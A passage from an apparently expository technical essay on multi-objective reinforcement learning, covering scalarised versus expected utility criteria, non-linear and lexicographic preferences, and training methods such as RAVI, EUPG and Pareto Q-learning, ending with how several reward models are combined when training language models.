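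Both examples depend on a jump at zero, which leaves open whether continuity also suffices under ESR. Rodriguez-Soto concludes that it does, and that the best policy can be stationary, but assumes without proof that any return some policy can produce is also a possible return of some stationary policy. The conclusion about stationary policies can't be right. In an earlier example, an agent whose utility was the smaller of two totals, a continuous function, averaged 6 with memory and at most 5.5 without it. The assumption itself seems plausible, because an agent that picks every action with some probability can imitate the beginning of any run by luck, but a stationary policy may be able to produce each good run without producing good runs often enough to match the average of a policy with memory.

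Continuity guarantees a best policy with memory if the number of possible rewards is finite. In an infinite sequence of ever better deterministic plans, infinitely many must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must agree on the second step, and so on. These shared steps form a complete plan. Because discounting makes distant rewards negligible, this plan has the utility that the sequence approaches.

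### Best from the start and best from later states

With a single reward, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every later state it reaches. If it were not best from one of those states, the designer could raise the total by improving the policy from there. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this property can fail for a non-linear utility function, even one that is strictly monotone and smooth.

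In the example, a run has two steps and no discounting. The first step yields (1, 0) whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent chooses between option P, which yields (2, 20), and option Q, which yields (3, 1). The user applies this function under SER:

u(V) = √(V₁² + 1) + V₂/20.

| Option | Total from the start | Utility | Total from the second state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 20) | 4.16 | (2, 20) | 3.24 |
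| Q | (4, 1) | 4.17 | (3, 1) | 3.21 |

Q is better from the start, but P is better from the second state. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the utility function is convex and a mixture of P and Q is never better than the better of the two. So the agent initially plans to choose Q, but once it reaches the second state, P has higher utility under the same function.

Rodriguez-Soto calls policies like this contradictory and warns that most algorithms, which evaluate a policy only from the start, would never detect them. Such an algorithm might return a policy that is best from the start and poor from every other state. The designer would also not learn that no policy is best from every state, which might be a reason to reconsider the utility function. The paper therefore calls for methods that check a policy from all states.

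The two judgements in the example appear to conflict because the second ignores what the agent has already earned. If the agent arrived from the first state, it already has (1, 0), and a company that sells its output at the end of the run will sell that tonne too. With that tonne included, the totals at the second state are (3, 20) for P and (4, 1) for Q, the same as at the start, so Q is better both times.

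Suppose some runs begin in the second state, perhaps because the equipment is already there. P is then best for those runs, and Q is best for runs that begin in the first state. An agent that remembers where it began can choose correctly in both cases. Rodriguez-Soto states that no policy is best from both states, but the proof covers only policies that behave the same way in the second state wherever the run began. The example therefore shows only that no *stationary* policy is best from both.

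Counting past rewards always removes the conflict under ESR, because the designer then compares the same final totals at every point in the run, but it may not do so under SER. For example, the earlier company maximises the smaller of its two average tonnages by tossing a coin before each run to choose between A and B, which gives a utility of 5. Suppose the coin selects A. Judged from that point, going to A has a utility of 0, going to C has a utility of 4, and tossing the coin again has a utility of 5. Counting past rewards changes nothing, because the company hasn't earned anything yet in that run. If it chose by these utilities, it would keep tossing the coin and never go to either site. It should go to A, because the utility comes from the average over all runs, and half of the others go to B. An agent optimising under SER therefore needs to commit to its policy rather than reconsider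 it in each state.

### Increasing functions of a weighted sum

One family of non-linear functions avoids these problems under SER. Rodriguez-Soto proves that some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state if utility has the form

u(V) = h(w · V + b),

where b is a constant and h is any strictly increasing function. The reason is simple. Applying h changes the scores but not their order, so the best policies are the same as for the weighted sum. For example, a company that sells at fixed prices may care less about each extra dollar, so that its utility is the square root of its average revenue. It should still run whichever policy has the highest average revenue.

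The function h can even have jumps. For example, a best policy would exist if the company's licence depended on its average revenue instead of its output of the first mineral. An algorithm that evaluates policies only from the start also suffices for this family, because the policy it finds is best from every state that policy reaches. Rodriguez-Soto leaves open whether a larger family has the same guarantee.

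The result does not carry over to ESR, even with a single objective. In the counterexample, the agent first receives a reward of 10 and then chooses between 19 for certain and an even chance of 30 or 10. Each unit of return adds 1 to utility up to a return of 10, 19 between 10 and 20, and 10 above 20.

| Choice | Returns from the start | Expected utility | Returns from the second state | Expected utility |
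|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reward | 29 | 290 | 19 | 181 |
| Gamble | 40 or 20 | 300 | 30 or 10 | 155 |

The gamble is better from the start, but the certain reward is better from the second state. Here too, the conflict disappears if the agent counts the 10 it has already earned. Under SER, h only relabels the scores. Under ESR, it also determines how much risk the user will accept, which can vary with the amount at stake.

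### Strict priorities

Some users have clear preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose a mining company always prefers the safer of two policies, however small the difference, and compares output only if the two are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries order words.

Rodriguez-Soto credits Debreu with the proof that a lexicographic order has no utility function. The usual argument starts by assuming that for every safety level x between 0 and 1, the company can choose (x, 0) or (x, 1), and that some function u represents its preferences. Since (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). For a higher safety level x′, even (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x. No two gaps overlap, and every gap contains at least one fraction, so each safety level can be matched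 with a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u cannot exist.

The argument needs a continuous range of safety levels and a choice of outputs at each one. Random policies often provide both. If the company only has to rank a finite list of policies, it can number them from worst to best. For a general proof, Rodriguez-Soto also refers to Skalse and Abate, but their result, mentioned earlier, rules out only a single Markovian reward, not every function of the value vector.

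A weighted sum can still rank first the same policy that a lexicographic order does. Suppose the three deterministic policies have safety and output values of (10, 3), (10, 0) and (9, 8), and the company prefers (10, 3). Under the utility function WV₁ + V₂, this policy scores 10W + 3 and (9, 8) scores 9W + 8, so any W above 5 ranks (10, 3) first.

The same method works in every finite problem. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at one of finitely many corners. Among the corners less safe than the preferred one, let d be the smallest shortfall in safety and D the largest advantage in output. Any safety weight above D/d then outweighs every such advantage. If the policy must be best from several start states, the designer takes the largest weight required for any of them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the idea with 10V₁ + V₂, although any positive weights would work in their example,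 because one action yields (1, 1) and the others yield (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The designer has to know d to choose the weight, and a small d requires a large weight. If the less safe policy were worth (9.999, 8), W would have to exceed 5,000. An error of 0.1 in the agent's estimate of safety would then count as much as 500 units of output, and the agent would effectively ignore output.

A designer should also ask whether the user means the priority literally. A company with a true lexicographic order would give up all its output for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Since two random policies almost never tie exactly on safety, output would hardly ever affect the decision. Many people who say "safety first" probably have a safety threshold in mind, above which output starts to matter.

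### Representing the whole ranking or only its top

With W = 6, the weighted sum gives the same best policy as the company's preferences but ranks some other policies differently. The company can obtain (9.51, 3.92) or (9.5, 5.5) by choosing among the three policies at random. It prefers (9.51, 3.92), which is slightly safer, but the weighted sum is 60.98 for that policy and 62.5 for the other. A larger weight would rank this pair correctly but misrank another pair whose safety values are closer.

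Rodriguez-Soto therefore distinguishes two relations between a utility function and a user's preferences. A *representative* function ranks every pair of options as the user does. A *quasi-representative* function only needs to have the same best policies as the user's preferences. A weaker notion is the *near-representative* function, whose best policies have value vectors within a small distance ε of the user's favourite. As with rewards, having the same best policies is enough only if training finds the best policy.

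Rodriguez-Soto's main theorem on preferences states that a quasi-representative function exists if three conditions hold:

- The user can compare any two options.
- The preferences are transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- From every state, some policy is best.

The third condition does not follow from the other two. The company with the licence can compare any two policies, and its preferences never contradict each other, yet it has no best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves the same for preferences between probability distributions over runs, and shows that adding a condition called consistency guarantees a deterministic best policy.

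Under SER, the theorem is true but is little help to the designer. For a single start state, the proof amounts to assigning a utility of 1 to the user's favourite value vectors and 0 to everything else. With several start states, it numbers the favourites from all the start states in order of preference. The designer can write down such a function only after finding the best policies, but the function was meant to help find them. An agent trained on it would also get no credit for coming close to a favourite. In the safety example, the weighted sum with W = 6 is far more useful, because it usually rewards improvements.

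### A user who prefers a coin toss

Under ESR, the theorem is false. Suppose a supervisor must send one of two equally skilled workers on a dangerous job. The supervisor has no preference between the workers but thinks a coin toss is fairer than picking one, and ranks all other probabilities by how close they are to one half. These preferences are complete and transitive, and the fair coin toss is the best policy.

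As shown earlier, a random choice cannot score higher under ESR than the best option it chooses between. The fair coin toss could therefore be a best policy only if sending either worker had the same utility, and then every other probability would be equally good. So no utility function gives the same best policies as the supervisor's preferences.

The proof wrongly assumes that the designer can set expected utilities independently. It gives the favourite distribution a positive expected utility and every other distribution zero. But the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so if both are zero, the toss must also have an expected utility of zero.

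SER can express the supervisor's preference. Let each objective be the chance that one of the workers avoids the job, so that the value vector is (1 − p, p). A utility equal to the smaller of the two is highest only at p = ½. The reason for using SER here differs from those given earlier, because the supervisor decides once and has no long run to average over, but cares about the fairness of the chances as well as the result. The *Conditions on Preference Relations* theorem doesn't apply to the supervisor, who has no deterministic best policy and so must violate the theorem's consistency condition.

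### How much each criterion can express

The coin toss is an example of a more general difference between the criteria. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including SER and ESR. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

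For stationary policies, they found that SER can produce every ranking that ESR can, but not the reverse. For example, ESR cannot produce the ranking of a user who wants a certain run to happen with a probability of at least 50% and doesn't care how far above 50% it goes. Under ESR, if a function gives this run a higher utility than the alternatives, making the run more likely keeps raising the expected utility, all the way to 100%.

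SER achieves this range only if the designer may use as many objectives as there are combinations of state, action and next state. With ten states and five actions, that could mean 500 objectives. Each objective measures how often, on average, the agent makes one of these transitions, and utility can be any function of the 500 averages. Subramani and colleagues accept that specifying and optimising such a function may be infeasible.

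They also prove that under ESR, a single reward can produce every ranking that a reward vector can, if the designer applies a suitable function to its total. The designer chooses the rewards so that each run has a unique total, and the function maps that total to how good the run is. This is only a limited argument against reward vectors, because the function may have to be very irregular. Subramani and colleagues note that the proof doesn't require it to be continuous or monotone, and that computers store numbers with limited precision, so an agent could not reliably tell runs apart by their totals. The result therefore has little bearing on users whose utility functions are simple enough to write down or learn.

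Once policies may have memory, SER and ESR can each express rankings that the other cannot. Of the two earlier agents with the value vector (15, 15), one picks an action at random and repeats it forever, while the other picks at random at every step. Both use each action equally often on average, so SER must rank them equal, even with one objective per transition. Under ESR, a user who cares about the smaller total in each run strictly prefers the agent that picks at random at every step.

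If SER can express preferences that ESR can't, the designer may wonder whether those preferences are reasonable. When only finitely many runs are possible, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that a user who ranks all lotteries over runs completely and transitively has a utility function under ESR if and only if the ranking also satisfies independence and continuity. Independence, discussed with Harsanyi's theorem, rules out a strict preference for the coin toss. Continuity, which here concerns probabilities, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a lottery that gives X with high enough probability below 1 and Z otherwise is better than Y. A strict priority for safety violates continuity because, if X and Y are equally safe and Z is even slightly less safe, any chance of Z makes the lottery worse than Y.

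Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the axioms are too strict or such preferences are mistaken. The answer seems to differ between the two cases. The supervisor has a good reason to violate independence, because the fairness of a procedure is not a property of its result. Refusing every trade-off between safety and output, however tiny the risk, is harder to defend.

### Options the user cannot compare

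All 17 approaches assume that the user can rank any two policies, but as noted earlier, some users can't. Suppose the company cannot say whether A, with (10, 0), is better or worse than C, with (4, 4). Giving A and C the same utility would be wrong, because it would treat them as equally good. If they were, then (10.1, 0), which is better than A, would also be better than C. But the company probably can't compare (10.1, 0) with C either. No utility function can give C the same score as both A and an improved version of A.

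Rodriguez-Soto's definitions still apply to such a user because they require only that preferences be transitive and that every option be at least as good as itself. A policy is maximal if the user strictly prefers no other policy to it. When A, C and the improved version of A are available, the maximal policies are C and (10.1, 0). A utility function that assigns 1 to both of these and 0 to A is maximized by the same two policies, but it wrongly implies that the company is indifferent between them, and an agent would choose one arbitrarily.

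A designer can instead describe the user with a set of utility functions, and count one policy as at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Pareto dominance has this form, because one vector is at least as high as another in every objective exactly when every weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks it at least as high. For the company that cannot compare A with C, the set might contain one function that favours A and another that favours C. The designer then keeps both policies, as for a user whose utility function is unknown, but asking the company more questions may never reduce the choice to one policy.

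## Training an agent under each assumption

If the designer knows the weights of a linear utility function, they only need to train one ordinary agent on the weighted reward w · rₜ. Training takes more work if the weights are unknown, because the designer has to prepare for all possible weights, or if the function is non-linear, because the update that most standard methods use no longer works.

### Covering every weight

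When the weights are unknown, optimistic linear support uses an outer loop to train one ordinary agent after another, each with different weights. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines this loop with neural networks and explains how the loop chooses the weights.

In the earlier example with two states, w is the weight on the first objective. The loop starts by training at the extremes, finding a policy worth (4, 8.5) at w = 0 and one worth (12.5, 2) at w = 1. These two policies have the same utility, 6.55, at w ≈ 0.43. This is a corner weight, where the best known policy changes. Training there finds a policy worth (6.5, 8), which has a utility of 7.35 at that weight and creates new corners at w = 1/6 and w = 1/2. Training at those corners finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs.

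The loop can stop there because any policy's utility is a straight line plotted against w. The best known utility at each weight is the highest of the known policies' lines, so its graph bends upwards at each corner. If an undiscovered policy were better at some weight, its advantage would be largest at a corner or an extreme weight, and the loop has checked all of these.

When several corners are untested, the loop starts with the one that has the most room for improvement. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) does this for the layout of an electricity grid, ranking corners by the gap between the current utility at each one and an optimistic upper bound. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a similar loop always ends. The loop never tests a corner twice, and the number of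 corners is finite because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies.

The result is complete only if each training run finds the best policy for its weights. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that no bound on the error is available. The loop also needs a training run for every corner, although Roijers and colleagues report that training for similar weights takes much less computation when earlier results are reused.

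A single network can replace the loop if it takes the weights as an input. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced a well-known version in 2019. Their network uses the state and the weights to estimate a vector of future rewards for each action. The agent trains with many different weights, and the user enters their own afterwards. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes weighted sums as the common choice and cites this work among several that use them.

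Such a network has to learn sudden jumps, like the one at w = 1/2 in the two-state example, where two policies and all their mixtures tie. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) warn in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that these ties leave the agent without a definite target and can make it switch abruptly between policies.

### Why the Bellman update fails

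Q-learning, a standard method for a single reward, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. This Bellman update assumes that the best action in s′ doesn't depend on the rewards that came before it.

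Peng and colleagues give the example of a taxi in neighbourhood A with three steps left. It can spend a step serving a passenger, for a reward of (1, 0), or driving to neighbourhood B, where each passenger brings (0, 1). Utility is the product of the two totals. The best plan is to serve one passenger in A, drive to B and serve one there, for a total of (1, 1) and a utility of 1. Staying in A yields (3, 0) and leaving at once yields (0, 2), both with a utility of 0.

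The Bellman update works backwards. With two steps left in A, the taxi can still collect (2, 0) by staying or (0, 1) by leaving. Both products are 0, so the update doesn't favor leaving. But if the taxi has already served a passenger in A, leaving is the only way to get a utility above 0.

### Adding past rewards to the state

The agent can make the right choice if its state also includes its total reward so far, R, and the number of steps left, t. Peng and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected utility then follows an extended Bellman equation:

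V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)],

where T is the length of the run. The utility function applies only at the end, and each earlier step just updates the total. With R = (1, 0) and two steps left, leaving A leads to u(1, 1) = 1 and staying leads to 0, so the taxi leaves.

The agent needs to know the time even in a task without a fixed end. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that discounting makes later rewards add less to the total, so the best action for a given state and total can depend on the time.

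Discounted totals can take a huge number of values. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), therefore rounds each total down to a multiple of α and fills in a table, starting from the last step. With d objectives, each step loses at most α per objective, so the whole run loses at most Tdα. Suppose that utility changes by less than ε whenever the totals change by less than δ. With α = δ/(Td), RAVI finds a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best possible, in a time of order

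|S|² |A| (dT²/δ)^d,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

This guarantee has several conditions:

- The designer knows the transition probabilities. (If not, a companion algorithm explores first and has a similar guarantee.)
- Runs have a fixed length, or discounting makes everything after T steps negligible.
- Rewards are bounded and depend only on the state and action, although the next state may be random.
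- The utility function is uniformly continuous, meaning that one δ works for all totals. This rules out functions with jumps, such as thresholds.

The running time grows moderately with the number of states but exponentially with the number of objectives. Even two objectives can make the full guarantee impractical. For runs of 100 steps, the utility function ln(V₁ + 1) + ln(V₂ + 1) and an error of 0.1, Peng and colleagues' formulas give α = 0.00025, so the table needs 400,000 levels for each objective, or 160 billion pairs of totals for every state.

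Their experiments used α = 1, which is much coarser. In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, RAVI scored 7.56 on Nash social welfare (here the geometric mean of the totals), against 6.41 for the best alternative. With five groups, it scored 2.31 against 1.18. An agent using an equally weighted sum scored 0 in both cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that RAVI generally does best, but there are exceptions. When utility was the smaller of the two groups' totals, RAVI scored 3.00, while a simple schedule that switched between single-objective policies at fixed intervals scored 4.07.

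### Learning from the utility of whole runs

Expected utility policy gradient (EUPG) avoids the Bellman update altogether. It comes from Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé's paper about the cook who gathers fish and wood. The policy is a neural network that takes the state, the total so far and the time, and returns a probability for each action. The agent completes a run, applies the utility function to the run's total, and adjusts the network so that the actions it took become more likely, in proportion to that utility. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

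−Σₜ u(Rₜ⁻ + Rₜ⁺) log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ⁻, t),

where Rₜ⁻ is the reward before step t, Rₜ⁺ is the reward from then on, and π is the probability of the action.

If a mining company's utility is the smaller of its two tonnages, training strengthens every action in a run that ends at (8, 8) with a weight of 8. A run that ends at (20, 0) has a utility of 0, so training on it changes nothing.

EUPG needs only one utility value at the end of each run, so the utility function can have jumps and the designer doesn't need its formula. But every action in a run gets the same credit, whether it helped or not, so the agent may need many runs to learn which actions mattered.

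### Training for the best average

EUPG optimises ESR. Under SER, the utility of a single run is the wrong signal, because only the average counts. Kubo and colleagues instead use a critic, the part of an agent that estimates future rewards, with a separate estimate for each objective. They convert these estimates into one number using the slopes of the utility function. Close to the current average, a smooth function is almost a weighted sum, with its slopes as the weights. The basic algorithm repeats three steps:

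1. Estimate the value vector of the current policy.
2. Calculate the slope of the utility function for each objective at that point.
3. Train on a weighted sum with these slopes as weights, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy.

Their utility function is a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function,

u(V) = −τ log(e^(w₁(p₁ − V₁)/τ) + … + e^(wₙ(pₙ − Vₙ)/τ)),

where p is the ideal result and τ controls the smoothing. Suppose the mining company has p = (10, 10), weights of 0.5 and τ = 1, and its agent chooses site A with 60% probability and B otherwise. The average is (6, 4), and the slopes are about 0.13 for the first mineral and 0.37 for the second, so the agent should visit B more often.

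Without the penalty, the agent would switch entirely to B. Its average would then be (0, 10), where the slope for the first mineral is almost 150 times as large as the other, and it would switch straight back to A. The penalty prevents this by making the new policy a modified copy of the old one:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(Q(s, a)/c).

With a penalty strength c of 10, the probability of A falls from 60% to about 54%. Further updates bring the average to (5, 5), where the slopes are equal.

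For finite problems with exact calculations, Kubo and colleagues prove that the gap to the best utility shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of updates. They also prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, which changes smoothly with the weights, and that these vectors cover the whole Pareto front. A user can therefore select a mixture by choosing weights, which a weighted sum does not allow.

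Their practical version is a single network that takes the weights as an input. On eight benchmark tasks, it had the best average rank among recent methods for hypervolume, the size of the region of possible results that the policies dominate. The proofs do not cover neural networks. The designer must choose the form of the utility function before training, but the user can supply the weights afterwards. The agent also needs the ideal point p, which is usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found the smooth Tchebycheff function the most robust option on strongly non-convex fronts, but had to keep updating an estimate of p during training.

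### Tracing the front first

If the form of the function is also unknown, the designer can compute the Pareto front first and optimise over it later. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves, for its setting, that with K objectives, an optimal policy for a strictly monotone function is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies from the front. Under SER, the outer loop for weighted sums therefore also finds the policies to mix for users with non-linear functions, if they accept random choices. In the two-state example, a user who wants to maximise the smaller of the two values should follow the policy worth (6.5, 8) with probability 7/8 and the one worth (12.5, 2) with probability 1/8. This mixture averages (7.25, 7.25) and can be found without further training.

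For users who need deterministic policies, Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors for each action instead of a single estimate. It can discard dominated vectors without knowing the user's utility function because past rewards don't change which vector dominates, though they can change which has the higher non-linear utility. For example, (4, 6) dominates (4, 4), and still does after adding (5, 0) to both. But the sets can become very large, as White's example showed.

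### How stored averages mislead the agent

Many researchers instead adapt Q-learning by storing one average vector for each action and applying the utility function when the agent chooses. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues show how this can go wrong under ESR, using the function 2V₁ − V₂V₃, where the second and third objectives are always negative. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both results have a utility of 9. The other always yields (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent chooses the second action because the first action's average is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5.

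Vamplew and colleagues call this fault value-function interference. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of settings. With learning rates of up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. (The learning rate is how far each new result moves the estimate.)

The same fault can occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent can go to a state where it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), or to another where it can get (8, −3, −3). The first two results tie, and Q-learning normally breaks ties at random. The estimate for going to the first state then drifts towards their average, (7, −3, −3), which is worse than (8, −3, −3), so the agent goes to the other state. Always breaking ties in the same way prevented 1,493 of these errors, almost 30% of all trials. Some remained, probably because the action that looks best also changes while the estimates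 are settling. A weighted sum avoids the problem because any average of two tied vectors has the same utility as they do.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate future rewards. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks policies correctly, but a utility function with a threshold may not. In a task where a submarine collects treasure, one policy finds 18.5 worth of treasure in 14 steps, but the user's limit is 13. If all estimates are 2.5 too high, the trip appears to take 11.5 steps, and the policy rises from eighth place to first. When the errors differed between policies, weighted sums also did worse.

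### A threshold in a random environment

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tested a threshold under SER. A spaceship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and works 85% of the time. The user wants the fastest policy that completes the round trip at least 88% of the time. The best policy is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back.

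Ding and colleagues trained Q-learning agents 20 times for 20,000 episodes, first with a constant learning rate and then with one that fell gradually to zero.

| Outward, return | Success | Average time | Final policy, constant rate | Final policy, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 | 4 | 0 |
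| Indirect, teleport | 85% | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The falling rate made learning more stable, but every run ended with the wrong policy. On the distant planet, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which seems to meet the target, so the agent takes it. That figure leaves out the runs in which the ship never reached the planet. Because two direct trips succeed only 81% of the time, the agent then has to take the slow route out. Adding past rewards to the state doesn't help, because the ship has earned no reward for success by the time it reaches the planet, whichever route it took.

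Ding and colleagues helped the agent find the right policy by giving a reward of −1 for failure. It then succeeded in 10 of 20 training runs with a constant learning rate and in all 20 with a falling one. But when they added a state that delayed the failure signal, it succeeded in none of 20 runs at the constant rate. On the original task, it also helped to give the agent statistics about episodes that never reached its current state, which led to the right policy in 15 of 20 training runs. A designer who uses a threshold under SER should therefore calculate the final policy's success rate over complete episodes.

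### Rewards after deployment

An agent that bases its actions on past rewards must continue to receive rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, say that earlier work had overlooked this. Rewards remain available in a video game, but a robot that learns to fold clothes or pour liquids may get its rewards from motion sensors and thermal cameras that nobody installs in a customer's home. If the robot were trained with a weighted sum, it would not need those sensors after training.

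Vamplew and Foale give an example in which utility is the smaller of two totals. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards. If it can see the first reward, it chooses the other and always ends with a total of (4, 4). If it can't, it repeats the first reward half the time and has an expected utility of 2.

They suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. Under SER this works well, because the agent should keep track of expected rewards anyway. Under ESR it can fail. Here the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which isn't enough for the agent to choose its next action. Suppose a different first action leads to a certain total of (3, 3). The agent should take that action if it won't see its rewards, but not if it will. The designer therefore has to know before training which rewards will be available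 later, and train the agent on the model's predictions if the real rewards won't be available.

Some agents don't need this information because their past rewards are the same every time they reach a given state. This can happen in a fully deterministic environment, or in one that gives rewards only at the end of a run.

### Learning from recorded runs

Sometimes the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Kim and colleagues developed AETDICE for this purpose. It optimises the combined objective described earlier, u₂(E[u₁(G)]). The algorithm works as follows:

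1. Add the total so far and the time to every recorded state.
2. Replace each reward r with the increase in utility it caused, u₁(R + r) − u₁(R), as in the earlier mining example with running totals.
3. Estimate how much more or less often the best policy would take each recorded action, with a penalty for departing from the data.
4. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions in these proportions.

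The designer must specify both functions before training, because the second step uses u₁ to rewrite the data.

The recordings have to cover different totals as well as different states and actions. In a small grid with three objectives, 30 random runs covered 32% of the possible combinations of position, total and time, and AETDICE achieved 68% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. The total does not affect what happens after an action, so Kim and colleagues could copy recorded steps to other totals. This raised the coverage to 74% and the improvement to 80%. Copying cannot supply information about places that no recorded run visited.

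Good optimisation doesn't make up for a poor utility function. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to combine speed with low effort, with most of the emphasis on low effort. The robot crouched to save energy and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a term for staying upright reduced this to 1.7%.

### Utility functions that change

A passenger in a self-driving car may normally put comfort first but need to arrive quickly in an emergency. Deschamps and colleagues study agents that face a series of such changes. The agent always has the current utility function but not the next one, and it has a single network of fixed size. They use ESR because later runs, which may use a different utility function, cannot compensate for a bad run now.

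With a weighted sum, the designer could enter the new weights. A general monotone function can't be described so briefly, so Deschamps and colleagues divide the range of possible returns into a grid and calculate the average utility in each cell. They multiply the network's internal weights by these averages, a technique they call soft masking. Similar utility functions therefore use similar parts of the network, which helps the agent reuse what it has learned. The designer must supply each new function when it takes effect and know or estimate the best and worst possible returns in advance.

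The grid becomes coarser as objectives are added. A network layer with 4,096 weights allows 64 intervals per objective if there are two objectives, but only four if there are six.

Deschamps and colleagues added soft masking to EUPG and trained it on 20 utility functions in turn. When the task was to collect objects in four rooms, the masked version's final average utility on 100 randomly generated functions was 0.77, compared with 0.51 for EUPG alone. In a task with six objectives, both scored 0.27. The agents had settled on one policy early and hardly changed it afterwards. The usual measure of forgetting was zero, which could be mistaken for success, so a designer should also check that the agent's behaviour changes when the utility function does.

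### Choosing a method

The table matches each assumption to a training method.

| Assumption | Suitable method | Information needed, and when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, known weights | One ordinary agent | Weights before training | Misses compromises if preferences are not linear |
| Weighted sum, unknown weights | Outer loop, or a network with weights as input | Weights after training | Imperfect training leaves gaps in the set of policies |
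| Monotone, SER, random choices allowed | Critic with one estimate per objective, or a mixture of policies from the front | Form of the function before training for the critic; function after training for the mixture | Wrong ideal point for the critic; uneven single runs for the mixture |
| Monotone, SER, no random choices | Pareto Q-learning | Function after training | Sets of vectors grow too large |
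| Monotone, ESR | RAVI or EUPG | Function before training; rewards usually also after deployment | Table grows too large (RAVI), or learning is slow (EUPG) |
| Monotone, ESR, recorded data only | AETDICE | Function before training; rewards usually also after deployment | Data cover too few totals |
| Monotone, ESR, changing function | EUPG with soft masking | Range of returns before training; each new function when it takes effect; rewards throughout | Agent stays with an early policy |

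## Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers who train language models face the same choice of utility function, because people want answers to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and these aims can conflict. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model for each aim to predict these judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the model trained in the first step.

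Developers who use several reward models usually add up the scores with fixed weights, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) notes that most earlier work does this. Fixed weights assume a constant exchange rate between, for example, harm and helpfulness. If the weights are equal, an extra point of helpfulness always makes up for an extra point of harm, however harmful the answer already is.

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed. The scores below are illustrative, and zero marks an acceptable answer.

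| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Minimum | Scores of at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making the gas | 9 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Refusal | −3 | 8 | 2.5 | −3 | 1 |
| Advice on which products to keep apart | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The weighted sum is highest for the instructions, while the minimum and the threshold function are highest for the safety advice. No choice of weights would give the safety advice the highest weighted sum because, like policy C in the mining task, it falls below the average of the two extremes, (3, 2.5).

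The penalty for moving away from the earlier model makes this result less extreme. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(u/c), where c is the strength of the penalty, as in the update that Kubo and colleagues use. Suppose the three answers were equally likely before training and c = 1. With equal weights, the trained model gives the instructions 51% of the time and the safety advice 19% of the time. With the minimum, it gives the safety advice 99% of the time.

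### One reward vector per answer

Non-linear utility is easier to use here than in most of the earlier examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward models score only the finished answer, so the return vector is that answer's vector of scores. The developer can apply any utility function to this vector and use the result as an ordinary reward. The Bellman update then works as usual, because the model receives no rewards before the answer is finished.

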